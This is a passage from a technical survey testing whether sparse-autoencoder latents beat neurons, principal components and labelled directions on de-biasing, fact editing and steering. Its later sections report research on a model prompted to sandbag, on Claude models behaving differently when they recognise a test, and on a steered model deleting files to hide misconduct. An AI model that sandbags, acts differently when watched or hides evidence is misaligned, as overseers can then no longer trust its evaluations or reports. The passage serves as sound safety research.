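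The closest thing to such a control is the row for latents chosen with labels. Marks and colleagues deleted the latents from the same list that contributed most to gender accuracy on the balanced set, which SHIFT never uses. This did no better than choosing latents by reading on Pythia and about five points better on Gemma. They conclude that reading found the best or nearly the best latents to remove. But each method deleted 55 latents from the same list of 67 on Pythia and 43 from the same list of 46 on Gemma, so the two sets of deletions had to be similar. The few latents on which they differed could still matter, since reading did 13 points better on Pythia's worst group.

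The neuron comparison replaces the dictionary with neurons. Marks and colleagues first tried to run SHIFT with neurons, but gave up because almost none were interpretable. They then used the balanced set to choose neurons, an advantage SHIFT didn't have. Even so, the retained share in profession accuracy, measured against SHIFT without retraining, was 0.51 on Pythia and negative on Gemma. Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons most important for gender also helped with profession.

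The neurons had disadvantages too. On a grammar task in the same paper, it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of the model's performance, while fewer than 100 nodes of an SAE-based circuit accounted for most of it. Those nodes included the SAEs' reconstruction errors, which can carry much more information than a single latent, but the gap suggests that 55 neurons may have been too few to capture the gender cue. The experiment also set neurons to their average values but latents to zero. The table has no result for neurons with retraining.

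### Choosing by meaning

SHIFT is the strongest kind of case for interpretable features because a person has to understand each feature to decide whether to delete it. In the training set, a latent for "she" and a latent for hospital wards can both separate the two classes. Ranking latents, neurons or principal components by how well they predict the label will therefore select a mixture of gender and profession, and more biographies of the same kind won't help. The knowledge that gender is irrelevant has to come from outside the labels. To apply it, SHIFT needs feature descriptions that a person can read, unlike the sparse probes described earlier.

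In his comment on DeepMind's study, Marks claimed only that SHIFT can remove a known cue without labels that isolate it. The SHIFT paper had made the stronger claim that the method works "even without knowing what those signals are in advance". The experiment is weak evidence for that claim, because the people who interpreted the latents had built the gender cue into the data themselves.

Another commenter questioned whether the problem would arise in practice. Interpretability takes a lot of effort, and a developer could instead put that effort into collecting examples that separate the two cues. Marks would presumably reply that some cues are hard to separate this way. In his example, a model might report either what it thinks is correct or what it thinks the human believes is correct, and data that distinguishes the two may be hard to collect.

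Concept bottleneck probing is the closest alternative to SHIFT, because it was the only other technique Marks knew of that works under the same restriction. It trains its classifier on the male professors and female nurses, so it should be compared to SHIFT with retraining. It achieved 0.69 of that method's gain in profession accuracy on Pythia and 0.82 on Gemma. It uses no SAE, so much of the gain doesn't depend on SAE latents. But its concept vectors also have meanings that a person can understand, so this comparison can't show whether the gain depends on interpretability.

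### Deleting the words instead

Someone who knows that the unwanted cue is gender can also remove it from the text. The online post *SHIFT relies on token level features to de bias Bias in Bios* tested this by deleting pronouns, possessives and gendered titles from the biographies, then training a probe on the male professors and female nurses. On Pythia, the probe scored 93.7% on profession and 89.2% on the worst group, slightly above SHIFT with retraining.

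That probe read layer 1, while the original classifier read layer 4. Training on layer 4 after deleting the words gave 86.5%. The retained share, measured against SHIFT with retraining, is 1.02 for layer 1 and 0.79 for layer 4. In another model, a probe trained directly on the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, reached 92.7% after the same deletions, so this version of the task hardly needs a language model.

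The post also shows how much of SHIFT's own gain came from individual words. Ten of the 55 deleted latents were in the embedding SAE, where a latent can respond only to particular tokens because the model hasn't yet used any context. Deleting only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy on profession and 72.3% on the worst group, close to the 88.5% and 76.0% from deleting all 55. Deleting the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

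Deleting words changes the texts and involves no directions, so it is not strictly a replacement ablation. But it uses the same human judgement that gender is irrelevant, and it shows that this judgement was useful on this dataset even without latents. Marks wrote that the result made him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder tasks, though he stood by the argument for trying it.

The post attributes the problem more to the dataset than to the method. It suggests testing whether SHIFT can improve a probe for deception, or make a reward model (a model that scores another model's answers during training) favour flattery less. A list of words would not be enough for either task, so success would be much stronger evidence for the method.

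### Replacing the human judge

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic score for comparing SAEs. They first rank latents by their contribution to a probe with weight vector w:

attribution of latent j = (dⱼ·w)(mean of zⱼ over positive examples − mean of zⱼ over negative examples)

The first factor is how much the probe's output changes per unit of the latent's activation. The second is the difference in the latent's mean activation between the two classes. If the first factor is 0.5 and the mean activation is 3.0 in one class and 0.2 in the other, the attribution is 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.4. The latent then accounts for 1.4 of the difference between the probe's average outputs for the two classes.

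A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, does the reading instead. For each highly ranked latent, it is given five passages that activate the latent and five tokens that the latent makes more likely. It then rates how strongly the latent relates to each concept, from 0 to 4. Karvonen and colleagues count any score of 1 or more as related, because the model tended to miss real connections. The procedure deletes the latents rated as unrelated to profession.

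They labelled 60 examples by hand and adjusted the prompt where the judge disagreed with them. The judging step is supposed to supply the meaning, but agreement after the adjustment was modest, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The final score compares the improvement with the largest one available:

score = (accuracy after deletion − original accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − original accuracy)

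This formula has the same form as the retained share, with the oracle in place of the original method. It gives 0.86 for SHIFT without retraining in the Pythia experiment, 0.44 for the neurons chosen with labels, and about zero for the random latents.

Karvonen and colleagues reached 90% accuracy on Pythia by deleting latents from a single newer SAE at layer 4, compared with 88% for the 16 SAEs Marks and colleagues had used. The result therefore doesn't require an SAE on the embeddings, although the gender information at layer 4 may still come mostly from a few words.

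They also tried a version without the judge, in which they trained a probe on gender labels and deleted the latents with the largest attributions to that probe. Across SAEs, scores with and without the judge's filter correlated at 0.81. SAEBench adopted this version under the name spurious correlation removal. Karvonen and colleagues explain that it avoids the judge's cost and possible biases.

The correlation is a reasonable basis for that choice if the aim is to rank SAEs. But the benchmark now uses the labels that SHIFT was designed to do without, so a high score supports only the claim about better directions.

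On Gemma-2-2B, the biased classifier in the 2024 study relied mostly on profession, so Karvonen and colleagues deleted profession latents rather than gender latents and measured the improvement in gender accuracy. For professors and nurses, the best SAE raised it from 64% to 83%. Marks and colleagues' Gemma classifier had relied mostly on gender. Training settings may explain the difference, since Karvonen and colleagues found that settings such as the batch size affected how much a classifier used each cue.

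### Targeted probe perturbation and its substitutes

Targeted probe perturbation works with any set of classes, whereas spurious correlation removal needs a dataset with two labels that can be made to coincide. The experimenter trains a probe for each class, deletes the latents with the largest attributions to one probe, and measures the effect on all the probes. The score is the average drop in the targeted probe's accuracy minus the average drop in the others. If deleting the "nurse" latents lowers the nurse probe's accuracy by 25 points and that of the other probes by 3, the nurse class contributes 22 points.

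In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues report both metrics mainly with 20 latents deleted. For most types of SAE, larger dictionaries were worse at removing spurious correlations, and deleting more latents didn't eliminate the pattern. This may be because a large dictionary splits a broad concept such as gender into many narrow latents. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow latents together, generally improved with size. The choice of dictionary therefore affects the score, but all of these dictionaries are trained SAEs.

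SAEs from early in training are a partial substitute. In the 2024 study, SAEs on Gemma reached an average of 85% of their final score on automated SHIFT after a tenth of training, or about 20 million tokens. On targeted probe perturbation, two newer types of SAE had 80% of their final score by then, while the original type needed 31% of training to reach 80%. These SAEs had already learned a good deal from 20 million tokens, so the results show that most of the benefit arrives early, but they don't show that it would appear without learning.

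An untrained SAE did relatively well on targeted probe perturbation when there was no judge. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to its dense activity: about 9,000 of its latents were active at once, far more than the activation's 2,304 dimensions. Selecting latents using labels may also have contributed. Among 18,432 random directions (the size of these dictionaries), the 50 that align best with a given probe have an average cosine similarity of only about 0.06 with it, but their sum has a similarity of about 0.4. Deleting 50 well-chosen random latents can therefore disturb a probe considerably.

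SAEs trained on a randomized network scored as well as other SAEs on this metric, but generally did much worse on the rest of SAEBench. Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing those scores directly, because probes on the randomized network start from much lower accuracy. Chanin's audit also advised against two metrics, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation.

These tests can compare PCA with SAEs on nearly equal terms, because labels choose the components and nobody has to interpret them. SAEBench plots a PCA baseline fitted to 200 million activations, with each component treated as a latent. Karvonen and colleagues note that baselines beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks, but that remark covers the whole benchmark and doesn't establish that PCA is better at removing a gender cue. For neurons, the best evidence on this task is still the label-selected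 version in Marks and colleagues' table.

### A labelled gender direction and other untested substitutes

Spurious correlation removal already trains a probe on gender labels to select its latents. An experimenter could instead project that probe's direction out of the activations without using an SAE. More precise methods exist, such as LEACE, which removes a labelled concept so that a linear classifier can no longer use it. Karvonen and colleagues cite several of these methods but don't try to compete with them, because they aim to compare SAEs with one another.

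Such a direction might well match SHIFT, since the classifier is also linear. The gender labels would have to come from texts in which gender doesn't predict profession. A probe trained only on male professors and female nurses would find a direction that mixes gender with profession, and removing it would damage information about both. The labelled texts could be about people in other jobs, so the experimenter wouldn't need biographies of male nurses or female professors. If those were available with labels, it would be simpler to train the classifier on them. The oracle is trained this way, and SHIFT with retraining only equals its profession accuracy.

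Shan and Mueller (2025) tried to reduce demographic stereotypes in Gemma-2-9B without impairing the model's ability to recognise demographic groups. Deleting latents chosen by their effect on the output reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions while preserving the recognition of names. For bias about education, deleting latents chosen by correlation worked better. These results extend the evidence to a larger model and to other kinds of bias, but both methods choose among SAE latents, so comparing them doesn't test whether SAE latents are necessary.

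A test that kept SHIFT's restriction on labels would need a substitute that a person can choose by meaning. One option is to write a few dozen pairs of sentences that differ only in "he" and "she", and average the differences between their activations. This needs no labelled biographies and no SAE. Another is to show a person the principal components, or the latents of a frozen SAE, with the same kind of evidence about each one that Marks and colleagues had, and ask which to delete. The comparisons above include neither option. The harder tasks proposed in the post would be a better test of a frozen SAE than Bias in Bios, where it might do well because a few of its embedding latents happened to respond to "she" and "her".

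## Editing one fact and leaving others alone

SHIFT was only used to stop a classifier from using gender. Editing one fact about a city in a model without changing the others is harder. Several groups have tried this with neurons and principal components as well as SAE latents, in some cases selecting from all three with the same labels and the same rule. That makes these studies some of the cleanest replacement ablations available.

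### Moving Paris to Japan

The standard test comes from *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. A language model completes "Paris is in the country of" with "France". In an interchange intervention, the experimenter runs the model on a text about Tokyo, records the activation at the end of the city's name, and copies part of it into the same place in the Paris run. The copied part may be a few latents, a few neurons or a subspace. If it carries only the country, the model will complete the first prompt with "Japan" but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

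Huang and colleagues score an edit on both requirements:

cause = share of prompts about the target attribute that now get Tokyo's answer

isolation = share of prompts about other attributes that still get Paris's answer

score = (cause + isolation) / 2

An edit that does nothing scores 0 on cause and 1 on isolation, for an average of 0.5. Copying the whole activation would, in the idealized case, score 1 on cause and 0 on isolation, which also averages 0.5. An average of 0.6 is therefore only a fifth of the way from this baseline to a perfect score of 1.

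The exact floor depends on the data. Llama-2-7B, the model in the original study, answered 94% to 97% of the unedited prompts correctly, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.47 to 0.49. Pairs of cities that share an answer raise the floor. If 30% of the pairs were on the same continent, the same edit would appear to transfer the continent 30% of the time and would score (0.3 + 1)/2 = 0.65.

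### Learned subspaces and learned masks

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses labels to learn a subspace for one attribute. It starts with k random directions at right angles to one another, which form the rows of a matrix W. If x is the Paris activation and s the Tokyo activation, the edit is

x′ = x + WᵀW(s − x).

This replaces the part of x inside the subspace with the matching part of s and leaves the rest alone. For example, if x = (3, 4), s = (1, 0) and the subspace is the single direction (1, 0), the result is (1, 4). Training adjusts W until the edited model gives the expected answers. Huang and colleagues also introduced a multi-task version, which trains both on prompts whose answers should change and on prompts whose answers should stay the same.

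Neurons, principal components and latents already exist, so the experimenter only has to select among them. A learned mask does this by giving each feature j a number mⱼ between 0 and 1:

f′ⱼ = (1 − mⱼ) fⱼ(Paris) + mⱼ fⱼ(Tokyo)

Training adjusts the mask using the same kind of labelled edits as DAS, and gradually pushes every mⱼ to 0 (keep) or 1 (swap). The formula works for any list of features, so an experimenter can replace latents with neurons and change nothing else.

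The original RAVEL study, by contrast, used different selection procedures. Huang and colleagues chose neurons with a learned mask, but chose latents and principal components with a classifier that predicted the attribute. The table gives their scores, in percent, for changing the language of cities that were not in the training data.

| Method | Cause | Isolation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 33.3 | 34.2 | 33.8 |
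| SAE latents | 5.0 | 91.8 | 48.4 |
| Neurons | 54.3 | 42.9 | 48.6 |
| DAS | 74.0 | 36.3 | 55.2 |
| Multi-task DAS | 51.7 | 86.4 | 69.1 |

The latent edit changed almost nothing, while the neuron edit often changed the language but usually disturbed other facts too, so their averages are nearly the same. Across all five kinds of entity, latents averaged 48.6, about the same as doing nothing. Neurons averaged 52.2 and principal components 39.5, but the selection methods differed, so it is hard to say how much of the neurons' lead came from the neurons themselves.

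SAE edits don't always fail like this. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), one group of SAEs reached 0.698 for cause and 0.736 for isolation on Gemma-2-2B. These SAEs read whitened activations, which are rescaled to vary equally along every direction. Their edits work, averaging 0.717 across the two measures, but this average doesn't show how much of the score depends on training. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* examined that question by running RAVEL on frozen SAEs.

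### Forty cities in GPT-2 small

In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) used learned masks for both latents and neurons. GPT-2 small is a weak model, so they kept only 40 cities whose country and continent it named correctly when given five examples. They tested four public SAEs: one from OpenAI, one by Joseph Bloom, and two from Apollo Research that were trained partly to preserve the model's output. The table gives the average of the cause and isolation scores, in percent.

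| Features | Layer 1: change country | Layer 1: change continent | Layer 5: change country | Layer 5: change continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| Apollo SAE, output loss only | 54 | 52 | 44 | 39 |
| Apollo SAE, output and later layers | 59 | 57 | 44 | 40 |
| DAS | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |

Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that the OpenAI SAE matches neurons but doesn't exceed them, and that the other SAEs do worse. The OpenAI SAE is one or two points ahead of neurons at layer 1, but with about 320 test edits per attribute, that lead could easily be chance.

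The near tie may mean very little, because the floor in this experiment is well above 50. Chaudhary and Geiger generated 1,600 edits for each attribute, which is the number of ordered pairs that forty cities make (40 × 40), so the data must include pairs on the same continent. To change the continent at layer 1, the neuron mask swapped 12% of the neurons. The country stayed correct 97% of the time, and the continent was correct 48% of the time. To change the country, the mask swapped 89% of the neurons. The country was then correct 96% of the time, and the continent 46%.

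Swapping nothing in the first case and everything in the second would give similar results if slightly under half of the pairs shared a continent, as they would if about two thirds of the cities were on one continent. The OpenAI SAE shows the same pattern, with 95–97% for the country and 49–51% for the continent. Perhaps neither basis separated the two facts at all. DAS clearly did, since it scored at least 93% on both facts at layer 1.

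Some of the SAEs also damaged the activation before any edit. When Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the layer 1 activation with the Bloom SAE's reconstruction, the model answered only about half of the prompts correctly. This probably explains why the Bloom SAE's edits at that layer scored below 50. But such damage can't fully explain every SAE's score, because the model answered almost no prompts correctly with the reconstruction from one of the Apollo SAEs, yet edits with that SAE scored 57 to 59. Adding only the change in the latents to the original activation, as Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend, would avoid the damage and make the comparison with neurons fairer.

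### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One of its two parts tests how well a method can find a specific variable inside a model. They trained the same kind of mask on neurons, principal components and latents from public SAEs, and used DAS as the supervised ceiling.

The RAVEL experiments used the continent, country and language of cities. Half of the test prompts are about the edited attribute and half are about another one so, as before, an edit that does nothing scores about 50%. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over all layers.

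| Features | Gemma-2-2B: continent | Gemma-2-2B: country | Gemma-2-2B: language | Llama-3.1-8B: continent | Llama-3.1-8B: country | Llama-3.1-8B: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 48 | 49 | 45 | 53 | 47 | 47 |
| Principal components | 63 | 47 | 50 | 62 | 48 | 53 |
| SAE latents | 64 | 49 | 53 | 64 | 50 | 55 |
| Neurons | 66 | 53 | 54 | 68 | 53 | 58 |
| DAS | 75 | 57 | 62 | 75 | 58 | 63 |

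Averaged over the six columns, latents score 55.8, neurons 58.7 and principal components 53.8. Taking 50 as the score without a tool, the retained share is 1.49 for neurons and 0.66 for principal components. The latents' gain is only 5.8 points, so these ratios are sensitive to small errors. Using the best layer for each method instead of the average gives 1.33 for neurons and 0.88 for principal components.

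In one of the other tasks, the model answers multiple-choice questions such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?", and the experimenter tries to edit either the position of the correct choice or the letter the model will give. Another uses school science questions in the same format. In a third, the experimenter looks for the carried 1 in two-digit addition, where every method was near chance on Gemma. Neurons had a higher layer average than latents in all 16 combinations of model and variable for which Mueller and colleagues report both. The lead was often small, and the combinations aren't independent, but such a consistent lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

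SAE latents did better against principal components than the paper's summary suggests. In the layer averages, latents beat principal components in every RAVEL column and in three of four columns on the simpler multiple-choice questions. Mueller and colleagues suspect that principal components did poorly on those simpler questions because the training set had only about 100 examples. On the science questions, principal components led by 8 to 17 points, which fits the summary's claim that latents did worst of all apart from swapping the whole activation.

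### Whether labels explain the gap

DAS has an arguably unfair advantage over SAEs because it builds its directions from labelled examples of the edit it will make, while an SAE learns its dictionary from unlabelled text before anyone has chosen a task. Mueller and colleagues accept this and treat DAS as an upper bound. DAS's lead shows that better linear directions exist, but it doesn't show that SAEs are a poor way to find directions without labels.

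Comparing latents with neurons and principal components answers the objection, because neurons and principal components don't use labels either. In MIB, the masks for all three were trained on the same labelled edits, so labels can't explain why neurons did better than latents. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) adds another unlabelled method, MFA, which describes activations by the region of the space they fall in. With masks trained in the same way, MFA beat latents and principal components by 3 to 16 points on MIB's version of RAVEL, and beat neurons in five of six cases. These figures come from the paper's own run on the validation data, not the benchmark's private test.

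The masks could still favour neurons in another way. The training signal for mⱼ is proportional to fⱼ(Tokyo) − fⱼ(Paris). The signal is zero when a latent is inactive on both cities, as most latents are for most pairs, whereas nearly every neuron's activation differs between any two cities. A latent that responds only to cities missing from the training data would get no signal. RAVEL's training set in MIB has 100,000 examples, so lack of data is unlikely to be the main problem there, but it could matter for the multiple-choice task. A mask that selected groups of similar latents together would help test this.

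DAS has a different weakness. It searches for any subspace that produces the expected answers, so it could find one that the model doesn't normally use, as in Lamsiyah and colleagues' example with three coordinates. Huang and colleagues' tests on new cities give some protection against this. The problem gets worse with more flexible methods. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report two new entries on MIB's leaderboard, both of which extend DAS with non-linear functions. On Llama-3.1-8B, the simpler one averaged 84 for continents, 70 for countries and 72 for languages, 9 to 12 points above DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that sufficiently flexible methods can learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model, and call for more controls.

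A random subspace is one such control. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) trained a new method at every layer on MIB's tasks, in 1,188 runs, and compared it with random subspaces. On RAVEL, the method's accuracy followed the random subspace's through the whole network. Without that comparison, an accuracy above 50 could have looked like a modest success. It is more likely that the method found little on RAVEL than that the metric is insensitive, because the metric does separate DAS from a swap of the whole activation.

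### Supervised dictionaries for a name-completion task

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) reports the best result for SAEs on editing. The paper studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Three attributes describe each prompt: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two appears first.

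Makelov and colleagues built a supervised feature dictionary with one vector for each value of each attribute. The vector for "Mary" as the answer is

u(Mary) = average activation when the answer is Mary − average activation over all prompts.

To change the answer from Mary to Alex, they add u(Alex) − u(Mary). This method uses labels but, unlike DAS, does not train on the results of edits. They count an edit as accurate if it produces the same next word as inserting the activation from a real prompt with the new name.

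For an SAE, they allow the same number of changes. They remove one latent that was active on the original prompt and add one that was active on the prompt with the new name. In one version, they choose the pair separately for each edit to bring the result as close as possible to the new prompt's activation. In the other, they choose latents that are active mainly on prompts with the relevant attribute value, such as those whose answer is Mary.

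A two-latent edit can cheat by replacing everything. An SAE with a separate latent for every combination of the three attributes could reconstruct each prompt from a single latent, and swapping that latent would change all the attributes at once. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the reconstruction each edit removes. If latent j contributes zⱼdⱼ to the reconstruction x̂, its weight is

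weight of latent j = (zⱼdⱼ) · (x̂ − b) / ‖x̂ − b‖²

and the weights of all the latents add up to 1. A good edit is accurate and removes little weight.

SAEs of the original design did much worse than the supervised dictionary. Two newer designs, gated SAEs and SAEs that keep only the k largest latents, were competitive with it, especially when the experimenters chose latents separately for each edit. Makelov and colleagues (2024) concluded in the first version of their paper that SAEs fell short of supervised dictionaries. They changed their assessment after adding the newer designs and choosing SAEs for editing more carefully.

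They also ran a replacement ablation, using a frozen SAE with random decoder directions. It did significantly worse with the same editing procedure, so the SAEs' success here depended at least partly on their learned directions, not just on the search for the best pair of latents.

The result is narrower than MIB's. The competitive SAEs were trained on activations from the name-completion task, while MIB used SAEs trained for general use. When Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs of the original design on general text, they did even worse at editing. Choosing latents separately for each edit also requires the activation from the prompt with the new name, which isn't available when someone wants a single edit that works on any prompt.

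This comparison doesn't include neurons or principal components, so it doesn't show whether a basis that takes less compute to obtain would have done as well. MIB includes the same task on GPT-2 small, where masks on principal components and on neurons performed almost equally, but it doesn't report SAE results for that task.

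## Steering behaviour: chosen latents against random, unrelated and labelled directions

The edits in RAVEL each targeted one fact. Steering usually targets broader behaviour, such as how often a model refuses requests, and almost any large change to the activations will affect behaviour somehow. A direction can therefore seem to work even if it is unrelated to the target behaviour.

*Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?*, a small experiment published online, studied sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. A model might sandbag to hide dangerous abilities. The experimenters told Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that it would be shut down if it seemed too competent, and instructed it to get as many answers wrong as possible. Its accuracy on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security fell from 58.6% to 15.6%.

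They then steered the model with 15 latents from an SAE made by Goodfire. Five had descriptions related to deception or testing, five had descriptions related to expertise or truthfulness, and five were meant to be irrelevant. They tried each latent at two positive and two negative strengths and calculated

recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6).

For comparison, they added a short passage to the prompt telling the model that it was now deployed and didn't have to worry about being shut down. The table gives the best recovery for three of the latents and for this passage, with the accuracy each recovery implies.

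| Intervention | Recovery (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Latent for misrepresenting one's true capability | 24.7 | 26.2 |
| Latent for probability word problems | 26.3 | 26.9 |
| Latent for Japanese emoticons | 21.8 | 25.0 |
| Passage added to the prompt | 83.3 | 51.4 |

Treating the word-problem latent as a substitute for the relevant one gives a retained share of 1.06. According to the post, it is unclear why the emoticon latent worked, but the accuracies suggest it may have worked by merely scrambling the model's answers. The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. A model that systematically avoids correct answers scores below that, and scrambling its answers would bring it back up to about 25%. The floor for the recovery score is therefore about 22%, not zero. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so the accuracies for all three latents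 are within two standard errors of guessing, even though they are among the best results of 60 runs.

In the paper version, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) conclude that relevant latents can partly recover the hidden ability. They report that 12 of the 14 best runs used latents related to sandbagging or to answering multiple-choice questions. The other two used the emoticon latent, so the 12 must include runs with the word-problem latent, which the post had listed as unrelated. If that latent counts as relevant, 44 of the 60 runs used relevant latents, and chance alone would put about ten of them in the top 14.

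Nguyen and colleagues also steered with directions from linear probes trained to separate test prompts from real ones. These recovered less than 5%, but that may not be evidence in favour of latents. The probes they favoured came from much earlier layers than the SAE, so edits of the same nominal strength may not have been equally disruptive. If the latents worked by scrambling answers, the probe directions may have recovered less because they scrambled answers less.

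The experiment is small, with 15 hand-picked latents and one model, which underperformed because of a prompt. A model that had learned to hide its abilities might respond differently to steering, and the experimenters don't expect the added passage to work on a competent model.

### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude

Anthropic ran a larger experiment, with random latents as a control, for the system card, a report it published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model often remarked that a scenario looked like a test. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests, in which case it might behave worse in real use.

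The team chose 14 directions that might represent this recognition. Ten were SAE latents. Over the course of training, four of these had become more active on tests of misbehaviour, including one labelled "Fake or suspicious content". The team found the other six by less systematic methods, such as looking at which latents were active when the model mentioned being tested. The remaining four were contrastive vectors, which don't require an SAE. For each, the team took the model's activation on a sentence such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted its activation on "The following is a real scenario".

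They then steered the model away from each direction, at every token, in 100 scenarios that offered a chance to misbehave. Without steering, the model mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 directions significantly reduced the mentions. Misbehaviour rose to at most 8–9%, and for most directions it was 1–5% or still zero. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without steering.

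As a control, the team suppressed ten random latents from the same SAE, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones. Suppressing these also reduced mentions of testing, but by less, and the model never misbehaved. Anthropic takes this as evidence that steering strongly in an arbitrary direction isn't enough to produce misbehaviour.

Ten random latents can't support a strong claim about any single chosen latent, because the lowest possible p-value under the (K + 1)/(N + 1) formula is 1/11, or about 0.09. Comparing all ten chosen latents with the ten random ones is more informative. If at least four of the chosen latents caused some misbehaviour and none of the random ones did, a difference that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. However, a latent with a 1% misbehaviour rate would count towards those four because of a single scenario.

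The random latents test whether the choice of latents matters, but not whether the SAE is needed. The contrastive vectors come closer to testing that, and some of them also had an effect. In a second experiment, another model tried to provoke bad behaviour in 50 automated audits. Anthropic reports that suppressing either the "Fake or suspicious content" latent or the fictional-versus-real contrastive vector increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. The effect therefore didn't require an SAE. It may still have required human-readable meaning, since people chose the sentences behind the contrastive vectors for what they mean.

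The contrastive vectors had no matched control. The team scaled all the latents to a common length, so the random latents matched the chosen ones, but it multiplied the contrastive vectors by a fixed number, which left their lengths varied. This affects Anthropic's main example of changed behaviour, which suppressed a contrastive vector for being tested versus having a conversation. The model then deleted files that would expose its misconduct, and it did not discuss whether it should. Skipping that discussion is unusual for its unsteered misbehaviour, and Anthropic acknowledges that the edit may simply have impaired its reasoning.

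The effect also varied between tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to one or a few cases. In scenarios about financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero. An earlier version of the model was more sensitive, and some directions made it misbehave more often than Claude Sonnet 4.

A direction might also combine recognition of tests with a tendency to behave well, so that suppressing it weakens both. Comparisons with random latents can't rule this out. Anthropic considers it less likely because the contrastive sentences don't mention good or bad conduct, and the texts that activate the chosen latents don't seem to be about ethics. Most random latents are probably inactive in these scenarios, which makes them a weak control. A stricter control would use latents that are just as active there but have unrelated descriptions, such as office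 email.

Anthropic also tested the latents without steering. In 1,000 responses from the earlier version, the activity of the four latents that had grown during training predicted misbehaviour better than chance, but only weakly. This is more direct evidence about the model's ordinary behaviour than steering is, and it suggests that these latents account for only a small part of that behaviour.

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that similar steering reduced mentions of testing but hardly changed misbehaviour. In the next model, according to Anthropic's findings quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic suggested that the model might be more willing to assist misuse in real deployments than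 in tests, or that asking whether a situation is a test might be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also ask this in deployment. thezvi says the second hypothesis shouldn't be very difficult to test. The quoted passage includes no comparison with random latents, so it gives less reason than the Sonnet 4.5 result to attribute the increases to evaluation awareness. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic suppressed three contrastive vectors and again described the effect as modest.

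### When a random latent makes refusal collapse

A random control is easy to interpret when it has little effect. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one that had a larger effect than the latent they were testing. They trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 chat models and looked for a latent that would make the models refuse requests, whether harmful or not. The table shows the percentage of requests that two of the models refused from a mixed set of harmless and harmful ones.

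| Steering | Qwen3-1.7B: harmless | Qwen3-1.7B: harmful | Qwen3-4B: harmless | Qwen3-4B: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 41.7 | 0.8 | 76.0 |
| Random latent | 0.0 | 0.3 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| Target latent | 10.6 | 66.7 | 28.5 | 93.0 |

The target latent increased refusals of harmful requests, while the random latent nearly eliminated them. He et al. conclude that the choice of latent is critical. On the larger model, the share of the target latent's gain retained by the random latent is (1.2 − 76.0)/(93.0 − 76.0) = −4.4. This is weak evidence of whether the target latent represents refusal, because the random latent clearly had a drastic effect of its own.

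The refusal measure makes it hard to tell whether a model helped with a harmful request or produced gibberish. It counts a response as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so both outcomes score zero.

The target latent had the same effect at higher strengths. As He and colleagues increased its strength, refusals of harmful requests peaked at strengths of about 0.3 to 0.5 and then fell to nearly zero, which they attribute to the edit disrupting the model's reasoning. They used the peak range for their main experiments. The random latent may disrupt the model at a lower strength, so a strength that suits the target could be far too high for the random latent.

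If a random control has a large effect of its own, its strength needs to be matched to the target's. Making the two edits equal in length is a start, but edits of the same length can do very different amounts of damage. The experimenter can instead try both directions at a range of strengths and record the damage at each one, for example by measuring how much worse the model becomes at predicting ordinary text. Suppose the target latent raises that error by 5% at its best strength, and the random latent does the same at a quarter of the strength. Those are the two settings to compare. If the random latent leaves refusals at 76% while the target raises them to 93%, the increase is due to the target's direction, but if both raise refusals to 93%, the target has no special role.

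He and colleagues considered every latent that was active on at least five tokens of an example refusal and kept the one that steered best, but they don't describe a comparable search for the random latent. They also had a better substitute available. To choose the layer, they computed a refusal direction by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. To be chosen, the direction had to make the model refuse some harmless requests when added. Their results table doesn't include this direction, so we can't tell whether the latent steers any better.

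### Latents against labelled directions

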